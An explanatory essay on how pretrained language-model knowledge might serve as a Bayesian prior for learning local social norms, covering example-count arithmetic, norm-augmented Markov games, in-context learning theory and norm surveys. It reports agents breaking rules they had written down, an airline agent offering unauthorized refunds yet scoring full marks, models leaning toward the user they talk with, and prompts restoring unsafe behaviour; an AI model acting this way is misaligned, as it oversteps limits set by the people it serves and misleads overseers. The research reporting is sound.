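# Pretrained language-model knowledge as a prior for learning norms from few examples

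## Norms, priors and learning from few examples

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents learn unfamiliar rules from those around them, opens with the example of a new member of staff at a care home who has to learn unwritten rules. Some walking routes through the common room disturb the residents, the television channel may change only at certain times and in certain ways, and the residents line up for snacks in a way that everyone but the newcomer takes for granted. People expect a new colleague to learn these rules fairly quickly, by watching others and noticing a frown or a correction. The paper then puts a care robot in that common room, where it would have to learn them in the same way.

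Suppose the robot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. The robot then starts with a lot of second-hand knowledge about care homes, offices, shops and courts. That knowledge may let it learn the rules of a particular place from a handful of examples, where an agent without it would need thousands or millions. It may also lead the robot to assume that the usual rule applies in a place that has a different one. Researchers who study pretrained knowledge as a prior for norm learning try to establish how often each of these happens, and under what conditions.

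### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a shared standard for which behaviour is permitted, and a group upholds it through its reactions. Unlike a locked door, a norm leaves the prohibited act possible but attaches a sanction to it, which can be a penalty, a rebuke or exclusion. For example, a nurse might speak sharply to someone who switches off the film.

Li and colleagues formalize this. For a given norm, let $w$ equal 1 when an agent's move is permissible and 0 when it is not. The sanction is then $1 - w$, so every violation draws a sanction and nothing else does. Sanctioning in real groups is much less tidy. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawing cooperation, so the offender learns that something was wrong but not what. In the paper's experiment, a community of agents that share their reasoning with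 one another responds to a rule-breaker with the words "No response."

A general norm holds across most of the settings described in a model's training text, such as knocking before entering a resident's room. A local norm applies in one community, organisation or place, and may match the general norm or differ from it. For example, in a home where doors stand open all day, staff may say that knocking is fussy. When an organisation deploys an AI agent, the local norms of that setting are the agent's deployment norms.

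Arbitrary norms, also called "silly rules" in the literature, serve no evident purpose, so a newcomer has to learn them and cannot guess them. *NormGym* contains fifty, including a rule that the queue goes one step left from the counter and then straight back, and a rule that agents may move only on even-numbered turns. Members of one community in *Reading the Room* replace the word "because" with "brimble". Real dress codes and greeting rituals are similar, and people enforce them in earnest. Many real norms probably have both purposeful and arbitrary parts. A care home has good reason to fix a time for changing the channel, but perhaps no reason to choose six o'clock. A newcomer could guess that such a rule exists and still get the hour wrong.

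### What a language model brings with it

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Norms appear throughout the text, in novels, staff handbooks and online arguments about queue-jumping, so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about what people resent, even if nobody teaches it norms as a subject.

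After pretraining, post-training steers the model towards following instructions and giving answers that people prefer, for instance by training it on examples of good replies. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. Commercial models have gone through both stages, so "pretrained knowledge" is a slightly loose name for what they bring to a new workplace. If a model treats large payments as needing approval, it may have learned this from the pretraining text or from post-training, and testing only the finished model cannot show which.

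Both stages alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In-context learning changes the model's behaviour through examples in its input, without altering the weights. If the input includes a log in which a nurse rebukes three people for changing the channel during a programme, the agent may avoid using the remote control.

A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible norms before it sees any local evidence. Someone who has worked in three other care homes will think it likely that residents dislike losing a film halfway through, and very unlikely that only left-handed staff may touch the remote control. Bayes' rule then determines how far each new observation should shift those probabilities. A good prior makes a learner more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs fewer examples or interactions to reach a given level of performance.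 For example, a newcomer who gets the snack queue right after one correction is more sample-efficient than one who needs ten.

Artificial learners can differ enormously in how much experience they need to learn norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a learner among three experienced agents in a simulated landscape of apple fields and a river. It learned most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier reinforcement-learning agents had needed millions. The learner did not use a language model, but it chose among 68 candidate norms that the researchers had generated beforehand, and it could already plan its own actions and predict how others would plan theirs. It therefore didn't have to discover what form a norm could take, and much of its speed must have come from the knowledge and abilities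 it started with.

### Recalling, obeying, inferring and acting

When researchers write that a model "understands" norms, they may mean any of four abilities, and the evidence often mixes them.

A model recalls a norm when it produces it from training. For example, even with no examples from this care home, it can answer a question about whether a visitor may change the channel while residents are watching a film. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) studies this kind of recall and states its finding in the title.

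A robot can obey a stated norm by following instructions. If the manager tells it not to change the television channel until the programme ends, it leaves the channel alone. Inferring a norm is harder, because the manager has not stated the rule and the robot must work it out from who gets rebuked and who does not. Acting on the inferred norm is a further step. If a resident asks for the football while four others are watching a film, the robot may have inferred the rule correctly and still change the channel because someone asked it to.

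A model can be good at obeying norms but worse at inferring them. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its joint success rate (completing the task without violating a norm) was 44.0% when it had to infer the norm and 90.7% when they told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the norm.

Other agents break rules that are present in their input. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations. In each, a user hands over a job and leaves, and the agent can finish the job only by violating a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment that has only one. When the rule was in an internal document and the agent had standing instructions to finish the job, twelve open models violated the rule in 43.6% of runs on average. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared in the agent's input before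 it first used a work tool. A second model examined 98 of the violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning before acting. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the violation rate was 8.5%.

When the rule was in a document, models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so the gap between knowing a rule and following it is not a fixed property of language models. However, these agents only had to read their rule, and an agent that has inferred a rule from other people's disapproval may well follow it less consistently.

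An agent can also comply with a norm without having inferred anything, by copying the person ahead of it in the snack queue, but it will then copy that person's detour to the window too.

### Why a completed task is weak evidence

A norm forbids actions that remain possible, so breaking it often still leads to the goal and may be the quickest way there. Li and colleagues designed their tests so that the shortest path always breaks the norm. A planning program with no information about the norm completed every task and violated the norm every time, so a score based only on task completion would have ranked it at the top.

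The same thing happens in less artificial tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered to cancel a customer's basic economy booking and add a $100 travel certificate, though the airline's policy allowed neither. The agent got full marks because the conversation ended before the cancellation reached the database. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which tests agents against rules drawn from regulations, reports that agents under pressure often do well at their tasks while their compliance falls sharply.

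A grader can miss errors in anything it does not inspect. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. Only a check of the customer's record revealed the error, a loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155. This was a mistake rather than a norm violation, but a norm violation can also be visible only in the record. Grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for the four systems on which the paper made this comparison.

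Counting violations alone is no better, since a robot that stands idle in the common room all day breaks hardly any rules. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested avoided the prohibited acts in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Measuring joint success avoids both problems, because neither the reckless agent nor the idle one can achieve it.

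### Two positions on pretrained knowledge

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models "could thus serve as priors over norms". Their own learner started by giving every candidate norm a low probability, which it could raise only through observation. A language model could supply better starting values. Given that the setting is a care home in the evening, it could favour rules about noise and assign almost no probability to rules about left-handed staff. The two authors also suggest that a model could turn normative language into probabilities over norms; "please, not during the film" might be an example of such language. Both ideas come from the discussion at the end of their paper, and they tested neither.

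Still, their results give a reason to favor the idea. By the end of a run with five norms in force, the learner had found most of them, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The others had cleaned the river regularly, so the learner had never seen anyone move when it was that dirty. Background knowledge should make such a norm seem implausible from the start.

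The opposing view is that norms are too many, too changeable and too arbitrary for pretraining to track, so agents need a separate ability to learn them from interaction. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that a community's norms are whatever its members currently agree to punish, and that these norms keep changing and never cover every case. In one of their examples, an agent choosing suppliers for a retailer receives emails from a salesperson that disparage a racial group, or perhaps a political party. One community might want the agent to take the racial disparagement into account but ignore the political kind, while another might want it to disregard a salesperson's opinions altogether. The ability to recognize which community's norms apply at the moment of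 action "cannot be pre-loaded", they write, because an agent can't determine that from a list of rules written in advance.

They call this ability normative competence. It consists of detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that drew them, and adjusting. Formally, they describe a normative environment by which acts the group classes as punishable, how its members respond to violations, and how they all behave as a result. An agent is competent to within a margin ε if, across a range of such environments, its expected return is within ε of that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot be zero. They measure compliance separately, by the excess of sanctionable acts, whether or not anyone would have punished them, so a thief who is never caught could be competent without being compliant.

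Wynn and colleagues make the sharpest case against relying on pretraining. They argue that groups classify almost every act as acceptable or not, and that a norm can form or shift within a single episode of repeated interaction, long after a model's training text was complete.

The two positions are closer than they look. Enough evidence can overturn a prior, as long as the prior does not rule out the true norm. Hadfield and colleagues hypothesise that human normative systems share enough structure to make high competence possible, and a learner could transfer knowledge of that structure from one setting to another. The positions differ on what is worth transferring (the content of particular norms, or a general skill at interpreting sanctions) and on how much of a local norm an outsider could have guessed. If most deployment norms are variations on general ones, a language model's prior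 should replace many examples. If they are largely arbitrary, or if models keep applying the general norm when local evidence contradicts it, the prior will do little good and some harm.

Surveys of what models say about everyday norms measure only recall. When a model is given a few examples of a familiar norm, researchers cannot tell learning from recall unless they know how it would have done without the examples. Arbitrary norms avoid this problem because a model cannot guess them, but for the same reason they cannot show how much a prior helps with familiar norms. *NormGym* and *Reading the Room* both use arbitrary norms, and Gillian Hadfield co-authored both, as well as the research agenda.

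Comparing language models with agents trained from random weights gives a rough idea of how much pretraining helps, although such agents usually differ from language models in other ways too. Rules that contradict the general norm test whether local evidence can override the prior. An organisation's written policies mostly test how well a model obeys rules and acts on them. Online communities and legal jurisdictions supply norms that real people enforce, but a model may have read the community's rules or the country's statutes during pretraining, so it is again unclear whether it learned the norms from the examples.

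## Theory of how prior knowledge changes the number of examples needed

For an ideal learner, Bayes' rule determines how many examples a good prior can replace. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and it provides a standard for judging real models.

### Counting examples with Bayes' rule

Suppose the care robot is considering two rules about the television, one that forbids changing the channel while a programme is running and one that forbids changing it before six o'clock. The robot starts with some belief in each rule and then watches the residents.

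Belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that a norm holds divided by the probability that it does not. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a belief of 95% to odds of 19. If $N$ is the true norm, $M$ is its only rival, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are independent observations, then

$$\frac{P(N\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(M\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(M)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid N)}{P(x_i\mid M)}$$

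The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. Each factor after it is a likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of that observation under the true norm divided by its probability under the rival. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If each observation adds $d$ to the log odds on average, the learner reaches its target after

$$n=\frac{\log(\text{target odds}/\text{prior odds})}{d}$$

observations, rounded up.

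Suppose each observation is four times as probable under the true norm as under each alternative, and the robot acts on a norm once its belief reaches 95%. From a prior of one half, the odds go from 1 to 4, then 16, then 64. Two observations leave the belief at 94.1%, so the robot needs three. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over 68 norms, the number of candidates in the simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, starts at odds of 1 to 67 and needs six observations. With a prior of one in a thousand, it needs eight. With a prior of zero, its belief never rises, because multiplying zero by four still gives zero.

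| Prior belief in the true norm | Observations needed at 4 to 1 | Observations needed at 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 31 |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 62 |
| 1 in 68 | 6 | 76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 104 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13 | 176 |
| 0 | never | never |

A wrong prior adds few examples for this learner, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the prior probability of the correct rule falls. Lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million adds five observations. So even if a language model starts with nearly all its probability on the usual rule, a dozen or so clear examples should be enough to shift it to the correct one.

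The robot needs many more observations in the right-hand column, where each one favours the true norm by only 1.1 to 1. With the one-in-a-thousand prior, it needs 104. Behaviour that both norms predict equally well has a ratio of exactly 1, so the robot learns nothing from it, however often it sees it. For example, both television rules predict that the residents will leave the remote control alone at four o'clock in the middle of a film. The robot does learn something when somebody changes the channel at half past four, between programmes, and it sees whether the others object.

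This is especially a problem for learning local norms, because a local norm may agree with the general norm in most situations. If the two disagree in only one observation in twenty, a learner will need about 160 observations to get the eight that overturn a one-in-a-thousand prior. A good prior also saves the most observations when each one is weak evidence. Starting with a prior of nine in ten instead of one in a thousand saves 7 observations if each favors the correct norm by four to one, but 96 if each favors it by only 1.1 to one.

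Real evidence sometimes points the wrong way as well. Suppose that residents leave the channel alone on 80% of occasions if the norm exists and on 20% if it does not. Each time they leave it alone, the odds go up by a factor of four, and each time somebody changes it, the odds fall by the same factor. The average gain is then $0.8\log 4-0.2\log 4$, or 0.6 of what it was, and the one-in-a-thousand prior needs about twelve observations instead of eight. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

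$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of behaviour under the true norm and $q$ is the distribution under the rival norm. The divergence is zero when the two norms predict the same behaviour, and it grows as their predictions become more different.

When a norm has many rivals, the number of examples needed depends mainly on the closest one. One of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's candidate norms obliges cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty, and another sets the threshold at 35%. Only cleaners' behavior between those two levels is evidence for one rule over the other, so the assumption that examples count against all 67 rivals equally fast is optimistic.

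The formula also helps with the disagreement about what is worth transferring from pretraining. Knowing which norms are likely in a care home raises the prior odds. Skill at interpreting reactions raises $d$, because a learner that can't tell a disapproving silence from an ordinary one will treat each as equally probable under either norm. Pretraining could plausibly supply both, and skill at interpreting reactions would still be useful when the norm is arbitrary.

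### Why a real model may need more examples

A model that never considers a norm has in effect given it a prior of zero. For example, few newcomers would consider, unprompted, that a queue goes one step left from the counter and then straight back. The learner's belief settles on whichever of the norms it did consider best predicts the examples, so more evidence can make it more confident in a wrong rule. To correct this, it has to notice that all its candidates are predicting badly and come up with new ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't include a procedure for that.

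A model may also have the right norm among its candidates but ignore the evidence for it, for instance by applying the general norm despite three rebukes in its input. Or it may give the evidence the wrong weight. A model that gives it too little weight needs more examples. Overweighting is harder to spot because it looks like fast learning. Starting from even odds, a learner that treats a four-to-one observation as twenty-to-one will be more than 95% confident after one example, when the evidence justifies only 80%. A test that counts examples but not mistaken norms would score that learner above the ideal one.

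### The norm-augmented Markov game

Applying the formula to an agent requires specifying the candidate norms and how probable each action is under each norm. Research on people provides some of the groundwork. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) surveyed 200 people in the United States about a restaurant customer who leaves a tray on the table. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after seeing this, and more likely again after an onlooker asked the customer to return the tray. Bayesian models in which both norms and personal desires influence behaviour predicted these judgements well. However, many participants were already certain of the norm before anyone had done anything, so seeing somebody comply could hardly raise their belief. Any test of a language model on a familiar norm is likely to have the same difficulty.

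Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a learner on this idea. They started from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act over a series of steps. The agents' actions at each step determine the next state, possibly with some randomness, and each agent receives its own reward. They then added norms to create a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm $\nu$ is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it violated the norm.

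Each agent has a prior over the norms that everybody follows at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time, so an occasional violation does not refute a norm. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for its members:

$$P^0(N)=\prod_{\nu\in N}P^0(\nu)$$

The agent's reward is its ordinary reward $R$ minus the cost $C(\nu)$ of each violation, weighted by how strongly the agent believes in the norm:

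$$R'=R-\sum_{N}P(N\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in N}C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far. This weighted sum is hard to compute, so in the main learning experiment the agent simply complied with every norm that it believed at 95% or more and ignored the rest.

The candidate norms are prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition rules out actions with a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

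For the likelihood, the learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and plans around them while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate it calculates $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$, the total reward that an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $\nu$ is the only norm in force. It then treats better actions as more probable:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\nu)\propto\exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

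The learner infers norms from people passing up things they would otherwise want. In the simulation, an apple is worth 1 and violating a prohibition subtracts 1. In a simplified case, an agent can only take a neighbour's apple or walk past it. If there is no norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the learner expects the agent to walk past about 27% of the time. If there is a norm, the penalty cancels the gain and the learner expects 50%. Each refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the norm, and ten in a row would raise the learner's belief in it from 5% to 95%. Crossing bare ground provides no evidence because the agent is equally likely to do it under either hypothesis.

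The 68 candidate norms can form about $3\times10^{20}$ different sets, far too many to track, so the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as though that norm were the only one. Each belief starts at a probability of 0.05. This is higher than 1 in 68 because several norms can hold at once, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

In a full Bayesian calculation, the 35% rule loses much of its support once the 30% rule has explained why the cleaners are at the river. When the learner updates the two rules separately, both can gain support. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this probably contributed to the many false norms that their learner acquired. The learner's assumption that others plan competently also caused errors. One norm obliged a farmer to pay a cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's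 average belief in that norm was only 0.4, apparently because it often mistook a norm that was hard to keep for one that did not exist.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose using a language model to set the prior, $P^0(\nu)$. Instead of assigning 0.05 to every norm, the model might assign 0.5 to cleaning a dirty river and 0.001 to a ban on moving while facing east, another of the 68 candidates. If each example favours the correct norm by four to one, this would cut the examples needed for the cleaning rule from five to three and raise them for the facing-east rule from five to eight. Needing three more examples if that ban were real seems a reasonable tradeoff for learning fewer false norms. They also suggest writing norms in ordinary language and having a model classify whether behaviour complies. That might free the learner from a fixed list, although it would still need a way to generate candidate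 norms.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason why training a language model on next-word prediction might produce something like Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in.

In their simplified picture of pretraining, every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. A model that predicts documents well has to work out the concept from the opening lines. Later, somebody gives it a prompt containing examples: Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was. The model infers the concept that the examples share and continues accordingly. Its prediction averages over every concept $\theta$, weighted by the probability of that concept after reading the prompt:

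$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

After $n$ examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one has changed by a factor of $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log likelihood ratio of the rival to the true concept. This is the odds formula again, with the rival in the numerator. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. On this account, a log of rebukes in a care home would shift the model towards the kind of document in which people treat the television that way.

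Prompts don't read like ordinary documents. A biography moves from a person's nationality to their occupation, whereas a prompt made of examples may jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the model still finds the right concept if the information in each example outweighs the error these jumps introduce. They measure the information by KL divergence, summed over the words of the example, so longer examples help. An incident log that records who did what, when, and who objected would presumably teach a model more than a bare list of permitted acts.

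Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained from scratch on artificial text with five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts that were not in the training text, which corresponds to the theory's case of a concept with zero prior probability. Language models may still be able to learn arbitrary norms. A model that has never seen "because" replaced by "brimble" may well have read about groups that replace one word with another, and Xie and colleagues suggest that recombining familiar parts could let a model handle some unseen concepts. But their result is a reason to expect trouble with norms that resemble nothing in the training text.

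The same networks also differed from the ideal learner. Reordering the same four examples changed their accuracy by 10–40%, whereas the ideal learner multiplies likelihood ratios and so gives the same answer in any order. In some settings the networks did worse with a few examples than with none, possibly because the unfamiliar prompt format interfered at first.

A logarithm also appears in later theory. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an upper bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on in-context error for one class of models, where $N$ is the number of components the model mixes and $\tau$ is the context length. Doubling $N$ adds a constant to the numerator, much as in the norm example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy domains to large models.

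Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a curve that researchers can fit to data. With one favoured behaviour (+) and one alternative (−), the probability that the model gives to the next example after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

Here $\rho$ is the prior for each behaviour and $P$ is the probability of an example under that behaviour. The constant $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. It multiplies the number of examples, $n$, so a model with half the $K$ needs twice as many examples to overturn the same prior. A model that ignored evidence altogether would have a $K$ near zero.

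On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this curve fitted about as well as three alternatives with no Bayesian basis. Its average error was 0.163, and the errors of all four curves ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better than the others on artificial data. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best.

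Post-training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior for unsafe behaviour compared with the base version, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. If norms work the same way, an agent's trained-in habits are a starting point that local examples can shift. This would help when the examples show how a care home really runs, but it would also let someone write examples to talk the agent out of a rule.

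### Do current models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Results from recent tests differ greatly depending on whether the model reasons before it replies. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters without letting them reason first, and read their beliefs directly from the probabilities they gave to each answer. One task was to predict a biased coin from up to 100 flips. The models usually moved in the right direction, but small ones often stayed too close to even odds and large ones often went too far towards certainty. In another task, the models inferred which of four types of viewer a person was from their ratings of a series of films. Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the person's next rating.

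In a third task, which is closer to norms, the models had to predict whether a Reddit community would judge the author of a post to be in the wrong. They leaned more towards the author's side when they were talking with the author than when they read the same evidence passively. This bias could matter a good deal because a deployed agent will often be talking to the person who wants an exception to the rule.

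Instructions do not seem to fix the problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct ones, and still deviated from them when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user and received the user's actual choice after each of five rounds. The original model's recommendations matched an ideal Bayesian's at close to the chance rate of one in three. Training it on the user's true choices raised the match rate to 69%, and training it on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including the wrong ones, raised it to 84%. The model trained on true choices also held more information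 about the user than it used in its recommendations.

Reasoning makes the largest difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify a fictional protein from up to six test results, given the prior and a full statistical description of the proteins and tests. Without reasoning, the models finally gave the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian that ran its own experiments. With reasoning, their answers were close to the exact ones, and most remaining errors were in arithmetic. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results when it could only reason, but matched the ideal learner when it could run code.

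So for a current reasoning model, the arithmetic of Bayes' rule is probably no longer the main obstacle. But Filbry and colleagues gave the models the list of possibilities, the prior, and the probability of each observation, all of which a newcomer lacks. Their other task, guessing an animal from yes-or-no questions, is a better comparison because the models had to think of the candidate animals and judge the probability of each answer themselves. The procedure still gave every candidate the same prior, however. Reasoning helped in this task too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own stated probabilities for only about ten questions.

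Language models can also give inconsistent probabilities when they have no memory of their earlier answers. When Filbry and colleagues asked for logically related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that starts each shift with an empty context could therefore reach different conclusions about a norm from one day to the next, even with the same evidence.

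### Using the model's behaviour as the prior

A prior can be a list of probabilities for norms, but it can also be a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model provides a policy whenever someone describes a situation and asks what to do next. In *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proved a result about how much such a policy can reduce the number of examples a reinforcement-learning agent needs.

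Their algorithm, LINVIT, explores an environment and estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, but it charges the agent for departing from the language model's policy. In each state it chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{LLM}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. The solution is $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{\mathrm{LLM}}(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. This has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the language model's policy as the prior and the agent's own experience in place of the likelihood.

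To measure how far the language model is from the best policy $\pi^*$, Zhang and colleagues add up the KL divergence over the $H$ steps of an episode, averaged over the states that the best policy visits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{LLM}})=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{LLM}}_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, LINVIT then comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable reward after a number of episodes on the order of

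$$T\sim\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}\,H^6SA^4\log^2(HTSA/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The formula for $T$ in the published theorem leaves out the factor $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LLM}}$, although the accompanying text describes the number of samples as proportional to the divergence. The factor appears when one solves the last inequality of the proof for $T$.

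Suppose the language model matches the best policy everywhere except at one step, where the local norm requires something unusual. If the model gives the required action a probability of one half, the distance is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If it gives one in a thousand, the distance is about 6.9, and the bound on the number of episodes is roughly ten times as high. For the ideal learner of norms, the same change of prior raised the count only from three observations to eight, because the logarithm was one term in a sum, whereas here it multiplies the whole bound. If the model gives the required action a probability of zero, the distance is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Otherwise, LINVIT can still find the best policy from a poor start, given enough experience.

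The bound is far too loose to give useful numerical estimates. With ten steps and four actions, $H^6A^4$ alone is 256 million. Zhang and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on 134 simulated household tasks. It completed 97% of them, compared with 93% for the best competing method built on the same language model. This supports the general approach, but the experiments did not vary the distance between the language model and the best policy, so they do not test the proportionality.

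None of those tasks involved norms, and the choice of reward would matter a great deal in tasks that do. If the reward counts only completed tasks, the best policy may well break the norm, and a language model that respects the norm will then be further from the best policy. The agent would use its experience to unlearn the knowledge of norms that made the prior useful. Closeness to the best policy is relevant to learning norms only if the reward includes a penalty for violations, as it does in the norm-augmented Markov game.

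## Surveys of the norms that language models already know

Researchers need to know what a model's prior contains before they can work out how many examples it can replace. The simplest approach is to ask models about familiar norms and compare their answers with people's. The best models do very well at this for US norms. They are much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries, and in practice they often don't apply norms that they seem to know.

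### Everyday behaviour in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours (such as laughing, reading or belching) with one of 15 situations (such as a job interview, a bus or a church). In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its answers.

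The estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages (an $R^2$ of 0.89). When the researchers repeated the test with three newer models, GPT-5 reached 0.91, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 0.82.

They also compared the models with individual people by measuring how far each one's ratings were, on average, from the group's averages for the same scenarios. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give, it was still closer than 553 of them. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points despite its higher $R^2$, which measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with the human averages, regardless of whether they are all a bit too high.

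This comparison is rather unfair to the people, because they gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average opinion. Someone who doesn't mind kissing at the movies, but knows that others do, loses accuracy by answering honestly. The researchers argue that when people rate appropriateness, they are mainly reporting what they believe the shared standard is. This is probably partly true, but the researchers did not ask any participants to predict the average. Judging by the survey's margins of error, ratings of the same scenario typically varied by about 2 points, so a person would have to hold close to average opinions on almost everything to match GPT-4.5.

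The models also tend to make the same mistakes, and the errors of any two correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. All four overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3.0 points, perhaps because fiction makes it look more welcome than it is. They underestimated how acceptable mumbling is there by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 3.7 points too low, possibly because it treated this as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it 1.6 points too high. Shared errors make a second model a weaker check on the first, since both may have the same wrong prior.

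### What an average leaves out

These results show that models know the average opinion in one country, but a newcomer usually needs to know more than that. An average rating of 4.6 for kissing at the movies could mean that nobody feels strongly, or that half the audience is happy with it and the other half is appalled. The rating also doesn't show whether anyone would say something to the couple.

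The average is also weak evidence about any particular group within the country. The survey balanced its participants by gender, age, politics and education, so its averages combine the answers of people who may disagree. A care home in a religious community, for example, could be far from the national average on swearing and close to it on everything else.

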